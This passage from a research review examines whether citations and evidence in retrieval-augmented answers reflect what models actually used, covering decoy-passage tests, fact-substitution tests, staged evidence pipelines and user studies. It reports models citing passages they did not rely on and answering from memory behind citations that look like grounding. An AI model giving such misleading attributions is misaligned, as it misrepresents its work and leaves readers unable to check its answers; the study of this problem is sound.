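Wallat and colleagues designed a test for systems that retrieve several passages and cite a source for each sentence of an answer. They copied a few words of an answer into a passage that did not support it and ran the system again. Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

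Those are raw rates, and some of the altered passages might have earned a citation anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

In one of their cases, the question is who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answers "Heath Ledger" and cites passage 1, an article about the actor. Passage 4 summarises an episode of a Batman television series and mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers add "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ask again. The answer stays the same, but the citation moves to passage 4, even though the article about Ledger is still among the passages.

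For passages that the answer had not cited, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original prompt and the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, 52 of 371 citations moved, so the attributable rate is 52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%.

The control matters much more for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the model cited 58 of 69 such passages (84%) somewhere in its new answer, but it cited all 69 without them, so the high rate can't be attributed to the planted words. The original 55% may also include passages that the model would have cited anyway.

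Khan and Bhuyan ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with rewards for correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rates for previously uncited passages.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
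| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not lower the rate. Only R-Search showed a statistically significant difference, doing 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a shift of about seven points, so a smaller improvement is possible. All the models also received the same five passages, although the agents had learned to search for their own. But the result makes sense, because the reward for a right answer is the same whichever passage the model cites.

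Khan and Bhuyan report that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions about Wikipedia, but their test doesn't show that much. It shows that one citation in seven moved when they planted a decoy passage, and those citations may have pointed to the right place before. A citation that didn't move doesn't prove that the model used the passage either. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, because the planted passage contains the words of the claim, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

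The test also covers only the citation. The model could have taken "Heath Ledger" from passage 1 both times or from memory both times. To find out which, someone has to change the facts in the passage and see whether the answer changes too.

### Replacing a fact throughout the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, do this in four steps:

1. Get an answer with citations from the retrieved passages, and find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
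2. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles. Skip the case if the number appears in the question.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false number, the model used the passages. If it gives the original number, it answered from memory. Discard answers that give neither, and ambiguous ones that give both.

The score is

memory rate = answers from memory / (answers from memory + answers from the passages)

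For example, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is wrong but uses its evidence. Another set of passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

For this model, 35 of 426 claims (8.2%) came from memory. Across the five sizes of Qwen2.5 that Abbas and colleagues tested, the rate ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, at 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so readers can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory.

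These rates depend on how far the edit moves the year. The standard edit moved it by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of only two to five years, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 4.6%, and with 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3%. The smaller shifts are the fairer test, because a large shift can produce a claim that a model should reject, such as a film star living in the 19th century. The pattern also fits *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), which found in over ten million trials that a model adopts a supplied answer more readily if it already assigned that answer a high probability.

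Incomplete edits also distort the measured rate. In an early version, the researchers left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could still read the true year there. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Entailment checkers could not reliably distinguish between claims from a model's memory and claims from the passages. The measure was the chance that a checker would rank a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, so guessing would score 50%. The main checker scored between 45% and 55% on the six models, and three others were not usefully better.

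Abbas and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the answer whether or not the model used it. That is true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result, because their edit had removed the true value from every passage. The Seljuk answer was 1037 and its sources gave 1866, so a competent checker should have rejected it. On Qwen2.5-7B, the checker instead gave claims from memory higher average support than claims from the passages, 0.33 against 0.21. The experiment shows that these checkers miss a changed number. Even a checker that caught the change couldn't tell whether a model had used a passage that supports its answer.

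A method that compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages did better, at about 79% on average. But it mostly detects whether the model had already learned the fact, which it may not use when answering. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, but its answers still followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

Value substitution creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory, so it shows only which one the model follows when they differ. Usually they agree, and either could have produced the answer. The test also covers only claims that contain a suitable number.

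### One passage or ten

Abbas and colleagues also varied how many passages Qwen2.5-7B received. The memory rate was 9.1% with one passage, 9.3% with three, 8.2% with five and 7.7% with ten. These differences could be due to chance.

This matters for hard bottlenecks, which work by giving the answerer less to read. The one-passage condition is close to a hard bottleneck in which a search engine selects the evidence and the answerer sees the question. The model answered from memory about as often in this condition, even with no other passages to distract it, which suggests that a short extract would not solve the problem. Shortening the input removes the other passages but leaves the weights and the question, which are all a model needs to answer from memory.

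This was one experiment on one model. The passages were about 100 words long, and the model had not been trained to answer only from extracts, as it would be in a pipeline like FRESH. Such training might lower the rate, but it might not, because a model that answers its training questions correctly from memory gets the same reward as one that uses the extracts.

### How a model decides to cite

All these tests treat the model as a closed box. van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found, as mentioned earlier, that matching names mattered more for citing than the model's representation of its answer. They asked a question such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document stating that it is Kampala and once with an irrelevant document. After the answer, the model tends to open a citation bracket in the first case and end the sentence in the second. Let D be how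 strongly it prefers the bracket to the full stop. The researchers copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much of the difference each piece restored:

score = (D patched − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

If D is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after copying, the score is 3/6, so copying that piece restores half of the preference.

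The parts of the model that determined the citation lay along a path starting at "Uganda" in the document. An early layer adds information to the representation of that word, and this information passes to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the activity at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question's wording is the same in both runs. Later layers combine this signal with others.

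The researchers also amplified the components involved in citing by 20% in cases where the model had failed to cite a relevant document. Over 90% of the missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. This fits the Heath Ledger case, where the model cited a passage about something else because it contained a matching name.

van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so citing and answering may overlap more than their picture of two parallel processes suggests. The main experiments used one small model and one document at a time.

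### What a hard bottleneck would fix

A hard bottleneck prevents the answerer from using text that the reader never sees. It also keeps the citation matched to what the answerer read, because the system displays the text it passed on instead of adding a separate citation marker. This holds only if the bottleneck is narrow. A pipeline that passes on five passages and lets the answerer cite one of them has the Heath Ledger problem again. Planted words could also cause the selector to pass on the television summary, but the reader would still see what the answerer received.

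Selecting evidence first reduces post-rationalisation but doesn't eliminate it. The answerer can't choose an answer and then look for a source, because its source is already fixed. But the selector can still choose an answer first and then pick evidence to match it, as in the "predict-select-predict" chain described earlier. The answerer then does depend on the evidence, but that dependence isn't very informative.

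Limiting a model to the selected evidence does not stop it from answering from memory. Other methods address this by changing the last step. Creswell and Shanahan hid the question from that step, and Lyu and colleagues used a program to carry it out.

A bottleneck also doesn't ensure that the selected evidence supports the answer, as with sentence 2 on the stay in intensive care. Asking the answerer to check the evidence first may not help. Kawada and Kellis found that models that correctly rejected a proposed solution to a logic problem when asked to judge it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they had to give an answer. A reader could notice that the cited evidence doesn't support the answer, but not that sentence 5 was left out.

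The bottleneck does make testing easier. Abbas and colleagues had to find every copy of a number, and missing the titles roughly doubled some of their rates. With a hard bottleneck, the answerer receives only the extract, so a hospital could hold the selection fixed, swap the 31 and the 48 in sentence 3, and check whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no". To test the selector, it would have to edit the full report, for instance by changing sentence 5 to say that more patients on the drug had died by the end of the year, and run both stages again.

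## What staging costs or gains in accuracy

Staging can lower accuracy by hiding text that the answerer needs, or raise it by hiding misleading text. Past results vary widely. FRESH lost about one point on whole film reviews, the legibility tax was about 20 points, and hiding the claim on FEVER lowered one classifier's accuracy by about 40 points.

A simple formula helps to explain the differences. Suppose the selector finds sufficient evidence in a share s of cases. The answerer is right with probability a₁ when the evidence is sufficient and a₀ when it isn't. Then

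accuracy = s × a₁ + (1 − s) × a₀

Let s be 0.85, a₁ be 0.92 and a₀ be 0.50, which is what guessing achieves on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The pipeline's accuracy is

0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.857

If a model with the full input scores 0.89, staging lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, even though the answerer outperforms that model when given good evidence. To break even, the selector would have to find sufficient evidence in about 93% of cases. A perfect selector would make staging three points more accurate than the full-input model.

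A higher a₀ reduces the accuracy lost to staging, but a₀ measures correct answers that the evidence doesn't justify. A pipeline can therefore be accurate for reasons a reader cannot verify.

### When less text is better

For a₁ to exceed full-input accuracy, the hidden text has to hurt accuracy more than it helps. Text can hurt accuracy through its length alone. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five language models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Placing the evidence right before the question didn't prevent the drop. The paper proposes a form of staging as a remedy, in which the model recites the evidence before it solves the problem.

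Longer reasoning doesn't remove the need to select evidence. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distracting text became more similar to the question, reasoning models wrote more and got fewer answers right. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant visual cues more often than their base models did, especially when the reasoning models failed.

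In *SciEGQA*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured the possible gain using questions about images of scientific papers. Qwen3.5-27B answered 43.0% correctly with the whole paper, 69.7% with only the right pages, and 77.0% with only the relevant regions of those pages. Every other model they tested also did better with the regions than with the pages, by 1.2 to 16.0 points. But the benchmark favours regions because experts wrote each question to be answerable from the relevant regions alone.

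People had marked those regions. When models chose the regions from the right pages instead, Qwen3.5-27B answered from the crops with at most 52.8% accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B thus gained 7.3 points with the human-marked regions but lost 16.9 points with those chosen by the best model.

### Human evidence as a perfect selector

Elbakian and Carton made a similar comparison for text, using GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They sampled 300 items from each of five datasets. MultiRC and the trial reports of Evidence Inference appeared in earlier sections. SciFact checks scientific claims against abstracts, WikiAttack asks whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack, and HealthFC checks health claims against reviews and trials. There were seven conditions:

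1. The model gets the document and instructions but no worked examples.
2. It also gets worked examples, two for each label.
3. It answers, then quotes its evidence.
4. It quotes its evidence, then answers.
5. It gets the document and the human-marked evidence.
6. It gets only the human-marked evidence.
7. It gets the document without the human-marked evidence.

Condition 6 imitates a hard bottleneck with a perfect selector, so s is 1 and accuracy equals a₁. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GPT-4 first and Gemini second. The table omits condition 1, where accuracy differed from condition 2 by at most 5.2 points.

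| Dataset | Document and examples | Answer first | Evidence first | Document and human evidence | Human evidence only | Human evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 / 89.2 | 89.7 / 88.5 | 86.1 / 87.4 | 88.7 / 88.5 | 82.7 / 79.7 | 66.3 / 66.6 |
| SciFact | 84.3 / 82.0 | 87.0 / 83.7 | 83.3 / 84.1 | 94.7 / 94.7 | 90.7 / 89.0 | 63.3 / 58.7 |
| WikiAttack | 77.7 / 70.3 | 79.0 / 72.8 | 74.3 / 69.0 | 81.3 / 83.2 | 91.7 / 90.1 | 53.3 / 56.3 |
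| Evidence Inference | 80.9 / 76.7 | 87.0 / 83.9 | 88.8 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 88.0 | 92.0 / 89.3 | 72.1 / 69.8 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 / 78.7 | 83.5 / 80.9 | 78.3 / 81.9 | 94.7 / 85.7 | 85.0 / 86.3 | 67.7 / 68.7 |

Human-marked evidence alone gave better results than the full document on every dataset except MultiRC. GPT-4 gained 14.0 points on WikiAttack and lost 6.6 on MultiRC, whose questions depend on several sentences of a short passage. Restoring the passage around the marked sentences recovered most of the loss, so GPT-4 probably needed the context. Paranjape and colleagues found that human evidence helped on MultiRC, but their BERT model had been trained on such extracts and was weaker than GPT-4 at reading full passages.

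The gain on WikiAttack is probably inflated. Annotators marked evidence only in comments that were attacks, so an empty extract hints that the comment is harmless. This is leakage, even though humans selected the evidence. SciFact has the same problem with claims that the abstract doesn't address. Evidence Inference is a cleaner test because its annotators also marked evidence for "no significant difference". GPT-4's accuracy on that dataset rose by 11.1 points when it was given only the human-marked evidence.

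### Evidence first or answer first

The model has the whole document in both conditions 3 and 4, so comparing them isolates the effect of writing the answer or the evidence first. GPT-4 was 3.6 to 5.2 points more accurate on four of the five datasets when it answered first, and the difference was significant on three of those four. On the trial reports, it was 1.8 points more accurate when it gave the evidence first. Gemini showed no significant differences. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the order doesn't matter, which fits the Gemini results but not the GPT-4 results.

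Quoting evidence first seemed to help GPT-4 most on the trial reports, where accuracy rose from 80.9% with no evidence to 88.8%. But the reported counts of right and wrong answers show that the higher score covers only 179 of the 300 reports. It leaves out the 40% for which GPT-4 returned no valid quotation, and those may have been harder. Software that forces exact copying would prevent such failures, and *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that answers were no less correct with it than with free quoting.

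Answering first also has an advantage in trained models. *Make Your Decision Convincing! A Unified Two-Stage Framework* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a version of T5 trained to write the answer before the evidence with one trained to write the evidence first. The answer-first version was 0.5 to 3.9 points more accurate on the four datasets where both worked.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found that training a model to write an explanation before predicting a disease lowered its performance, and that putting the prediction first, with the same explanations, restored it. The paper suggests this happens because another model wrote the training explanations knowing the correct diagnosis, while the trained model, when it explains first, has to write them without knowing it. Any mistake in the explanation can then carry over into the prediction.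 Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* that only larger vision-language models could reliably explain before answering.

Selecting evidence before answering has helped most on very long inputs. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a sentence in a long stretch of book text. One hidden sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for the line numbers of the evidence and then the answer raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points compared with asking only for the answer. GPT-OSS-120B didn't benefit. On easier artificial texts, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini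 3 Flash were close to 100% either way.

The gains on NoLiMa may not come entirely from the line numbers, because the evidence prompt also told models to use only the text and allowed them to reply that it contained no answer. The exact size of the gains is also uncertain, because each length had only 16 placements of the hidden sentence.

### Wrong evidence and wrong answers

If wrong answers usually came with wrong evidence, readers could catch errors by checking the evidence. Elbakian and Carton compared the models' quotations with the human-marked evidence to see how often this happens. The table gives GPT-4's average scores when it quoted first, for correct answers and then for wrong ones. (Some of Gemini's published F1 scores are higher than its precision and recall allow.)

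| Dataset | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.63 |
| SciFact | 0.76 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.12 |
| WikiAttack | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.18 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.48 |
| HealthFC | 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.36 |

Items without any marked evidence could explain why the link looks extremely strong on SciFact and WikiAttack, where F1 drops sharply for wrong answers but recall hardly changes. Suppose GPT-4 labels a harmless comment an attack and quotes a phrase from it. Recall would normally count as perfect because there was no marked evidence to miss, but precision and F1 are zero. If GPT-4 instead labels the comment correctly and quotes nothing, it agrees completely with the annotators.

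For such items, the label almost determines the evidence score. The sharp drop in F1 then mostly reflects false alarms, and doesn't show that poor evidence caused the wrong answers. The published averages don't separate these items, so the size of the effect is unknown. On the trial reports, where every label has evidence, F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.38. This link is real but much weaker, and it is based on 20 wrong answers.

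Elbakian and Carton also sorted the errors by cause. In 40 of GPT-4's 55 errors on HealthFC, the model missed most of the marked evidence but answered correctly when given it, so a better selector could fix these errors. On SciFact, 30 of 50 errors were what they call "confounding evidence", where the model found the marked evidence but also quoted something misleading. That category would also include false alarms on items without evidence, so misleading quotes may account for fewer than 30 of the errors.

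Missing the evidence that annotators marked isn't always a failure either. GPT-4 missed most of it in 50 trial reports. In 38 of these, it answered correctly from the marked evidence and again after the researchers removed it, so those reports evidently contained other usable evidence. Agreement with annotators can therefore underestimate s and make a₀ look too high.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

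Du and colleagues also built a system in which a single T5 model first outputs the numbers of the sentences it selects and then answers from those sentences. They counted the evidence as correct if it included more than half of what people had marked. On FEVER, the model was right 95.1% of the time with correct evidence and 81.6% of the time with wrong evidence. Its overall accuracy was 93.1%, which implies that it selected correct evidence about 85% of the time (s ≈ 0.85).

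This version of FEVER has two labels, so random guessing would give an a₀ of about 50% and an overall accuracy of about 88%. The other five points come from correct answers that the model reached without most of the marked evidence. It may have used other valid evidence, facts learned in training or cues in the claim's wording.

In *XHotpotQA*, Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026) use the same formula to analyse a harder task. Each question requires facts usually found in two of about ten paragraphs, and the question and paragraphs are in languages randomly assigned from a set of 24. Their best pipeline, built from two fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, had an answer F1 of 51.62. The answerer scored 55.62 when given human-marked evidence, so imperfect selection seems to lower F1 by only four points.

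Their joint F1, which also scores the evidence, was only 40.49. This metric multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the evidence, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into an F1 score. If the answer is perfect but only one of the two selected sentences is among the two that people marked as evidence, the answer F1 is 100 and the joint F1 is 50.

The exact-match scores make it possible to fill in the formula. The selector returned exactly the marked sentences for 57.4% of questions, 37.0% of the answers were exactly right, and both were right for 22.0% of questions. This gives

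a₁ = 22.0 / 57.4 = 38%

a₀ = (37.0 − 22.0) / (100 − 57.4) = 35%

Finding exactly the marked sentences made almost no difference to answer accuracy. But exact agreement is a poor test of whether the selected evidence is sufficient, because selecting every marked sentence plus one extra counts as a failure. Barati and colleagues list several possible reasons for correct answers without matching evidence, including other valid evidence, memory and unsupported guessing. A reader could verify answers based on other valid evidence but not the rest, and scoring only the answers credits them all equally.

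### Whether more faithful explanations raise accuracy

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested four models on six benchmarks, using prompts with six worked examples that each included an explanation written by the model itself. They chose the examples either at random or by how faithful the explanations were, which they measured in two ways. One measure edits an explanation to support another answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer. The other averages three separate tests.

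Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average under either measure. This gain depends on a single case, Llama-3.3-70B on grade-school maths, where accuracy rose by 35 or 37 points. Without that case, accuracy fell slightly on average under both measures. Choosing the least faithful explanations lowered accuracy by 3.5 or 4.1 points on average, but under the second measure the whole loss came from the maths problems. The two measures gave conflicting results for roughly half of the explanations.

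These results give little reason to expect a more faithful pipeline to be more accurate. The evidence is also indirect, because the explanations were for the examples, not for the question the model had to answer.

### Training, length and abstention

Training the two stages together can improve both selection and answering, especially with human evidence labels. Du and colleagues trained their model to answer from human-labeled evidence, from the full passage, and from the two combined. Training it to answer only from the human-labeled evidence lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the dataset.

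*Going Beyond Approximation* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2022) describes a system that selects facts connecting a science question to each possible answer, then picks the answer with the strongest connections. A version with a fixed text encoder reached 62.6% accuracy. Training the encoder together with the selection step raised accuracy to 72.0% using only answer labels. Adding evidence labels raised it only a little further, to 73.5%.

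Reinforcement learning can also reward how a model reaches its answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, a reward called RARE led models to follow distractors in fewer reasoning traces and produced higher accuracy than rewarding only correct answers. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) trains one model to write and revise its evidence before answering. It drops training examples in which a single passage is nearly enough to answer the question, so the model has to learn to combine several.

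Du and colleagues gained little accuracy when they relaxed the bottleneck by giving the answering stage the full passage as well as the evidence. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points on four datasets and fell by 1.4 points on the trial reports. They also measured how often the evidence and the answer were both right or both wrong. This share fell on all five datasets, including by 7.2 points on FEVER, where accuracy rose by 0.2 points. A reader who used the evidence to judge the answers would have been misled more often.

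Selecting longer evidence is a milder way to relax the bottleneck. It raises s, because the selection is more likely to include what the answerer needs, but it can lower a₁ by letting distractors back in. In the opening example, suppose an extra sentence raises s from 0.85 to 0.91 and lowers a₁ from 0.92 to 0.90. Accuracy then rises from 0.857 to 0.864. How much evidence can be added before accuracy falls depends on the answerer. Thayaparan and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy dropped sharply as they gave it more retrieved facts, while their own system's accuracy stayed stable.

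Questions that combine several facts need much more evidence. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for the two to four facts each question required. The ten best-matching passages contained at least one of these facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. On a 50-question sample, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from ten passages and 86% when given all the right articles plus 20 irrelevant ones. This gap includes the difficulty of searching the whole collection, so it overstates how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy.

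On NoLiMa texts of a million characters, the search had to return over 202,000 characters to cover everything needed for the two-step questions, which is too much for anyone to check by reading.

Abstention changes a₀ directly. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed a model to answer only from the passages it received. When those passages were off-topic, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory, so the instruction reduced a₀ to zero. It also reduced accuracy, since the model was about six points more accurate with no passages than with ordinary search results. However, the two conditions used different instructions, and the questions were about well-known people and things, which favours answering from memory.

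In the opening example, perfect abstention would leave 15% of questions unanswered. The share answered correctly would fall from 85.7% to 78.2%, and the share answered wrongly would fall from 14.3% to 6.8%. The pipeline would have sufficient evidence for every answer it gave, and 92% of those answers would be correct.

*Sufficient Context* (2024), however, found that models without sufficient evidence gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts. Using the model's confidence together with a second model's judgement of whether the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy on the questions the system chose to answer. The second model's judgements were right 93% of the time. In a hard-bottleneck pipeline, though, the second model would receive only the extract, so it could not detect contrary evidence that the selector had left out.

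## Whether staged evidence helps people and automatic checkers catch errors

Evidence helps someone check an answer only if checking takes less effort than finding the answer. Fok and Weld build their theory of AI explanations on this point. In their main example, an AI is asked whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check that the line crosses no walls.

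Fok and Weld compare a path drawn through a maze to a certificate for an NP-complete problem, where finding a solution can take exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick. A valid path confirms the answer, but one that crosses a wall doesn't refute it, because the maze may have a valid path elsewhere. A small change to the question can make this kind of evidence much less useful. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit doesn't answer it, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need the shortest path to each.

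Highlighted text often has this weakness. In another of their examples, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The exception is a factual question with a passage from a trusted source, where a sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm, for example, is enough to confirm his birthplace.

Readers can ask both kinds of question about the trial report from earlier sections. Sentence 3 is enough to tell them whether fewer patients on the drug had died by day 30. They also need sentence 5 to judge whether the drug has a lasting benefit, so that question is more like the one about the three exits.

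Fok and Weld applied their theory to 29 tasks from published studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the explanations in the other 24 tasks clearly had this effect. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were published.

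A user who spots a bad answer must still find a good one. In one hypothetical case, an AI is right only 10% of the time, and its user always recognises when it is right and otherwise solves the task alone with 80% accuracy. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

### What people catch when the AI is wrong

To test staging itself, researchers would have to run the same system in both orders, with evidence before the answer for some users and after it for others, and compare how many errors each group caught. The six user studies in this section varied only what people saw, so none of them made this comparison.

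Their results also need splitting by whether the AI was right. If the AI is right in a share c of cases, then

user accuracy = c × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − c) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

An aid that makes people more willing to agree with the AI raises their accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong, so their overall accuracy may hardly change.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowd workers, 16 per condition, judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim raised this to 73%, and an explanation from ChatGPT raised it to 74%. Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the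 paragraphs. ChatGPT used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighted chain of thought. A model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses them. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights. This is a form of soft staging, but the user study tested only the colours. The researchers showed 63 students the same kind of responses, either with highlights or with the tags removed, and half of the responses were wrong. Highlights cut the average time per response by nearly a quarter, from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds.

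Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 crowd workers to check 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were false. One group had the full article, took an average of 45.8 seconds to make a correct judgement, and had an overall accuracy of 85.7%. Another group had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and averaged 33.0 seconds and 83.1%. A group with an AI explanation averaged 25.4 seconds and 80.8%. The differences in accuracy were not significant.

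The groups differed much more in how many answers they accepted: 71.5% with the full article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation. These averages make it possible to estimate how many false answers each group caught. True answers that people accept count toward both accuracy and acceptance, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, which gives

share of false answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

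For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered two-choice questions that the researchers had chosen because most people in a pilot study got them wrong. The researchers varied whether the AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

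| Study | What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| | Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| | AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Reasoning without highlights | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| | Reasoning with highlights | 84.5% | 54.8% |
| Irons and colleagues (estimated) | Full article | 91% | 74% |
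| | Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% |
| | AI explanation | 98% | 41% |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| | Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| | Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations and highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the ChatGPT study, people were 8 points more accurate with explanations than with the paragraphs when the AI was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the formula above, explanations give higher overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. For highlights, that threshold is about 75%.

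Many systems are more accurate than that, but readers' overall accuracy is a poor guide when missed errors are harmful. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 950 are right. At the rates in the table, readers with highlights would judge about 830 answers correctly, compared with 785 for readers without them. But readers with highlights would miss about 23 of the 50 errors, while those without would miss about 14.

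These estimates are rough. Accuracy varied widely between the students, so their gain of less than six points on right answers could be due to chance. People who rarely encounter an error may also check less carefully than students who encounter errors in half the responses.

The highlighting method also makes the model more accurate. Compared with ordinary chain of thought, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points in four groups of tasks, and by 11.4 points on puzzles and maths problems with unusual conditions. Users may therefore see fewer wrong answers but find each one harder to spot.

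### Quotations and arguments

When the AI was wrong, people did better with source paragraphs or links than with an explanation in all three studies that compared the two. Adding an explanation to the links also lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, from 31.8% to 23.1%.

The comparisons are not entirely fair to explanations. Si and colleagues didn't show the AI's verdict to the group with paragraphs, so that group couldn't trust it too much. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer. The estimate of 41% therefore shows what can happen when users think an AI is checking an answer it was told to justify. An explanation that a model writes before it answers could be less one-sided, but none of these studies tested that.

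The paragraphs in the same study also came after the answer, because the search used the answer as its query. They helped people catch false answers even though they had no part in producing those answers. This supports Fok and Weld's view that evidence can help people check a single answer without being faithful.

It also fits their distinction between questions that a short passage can settle and questions that need more. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the type of support did not significantly affect accuracy. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. They also did better with the article than with three paragraphs, but not significantly.

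Si and colleagues tried to make explanations safer by showing arguments both for and against each claim, or by showing the paragraphs and the explanation together. Both changes made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither made them more accurate overall than showing the paragraphs alone did.

Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. One included both the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

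### Whether people look, and what they do next

Evidence can help only people who open it, and how often people did so differed between two studies. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked at least one link for only 22% to 28% of the responses that had links. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 64% of participants opened both available documents for every claim, and only three of 208 opened none.

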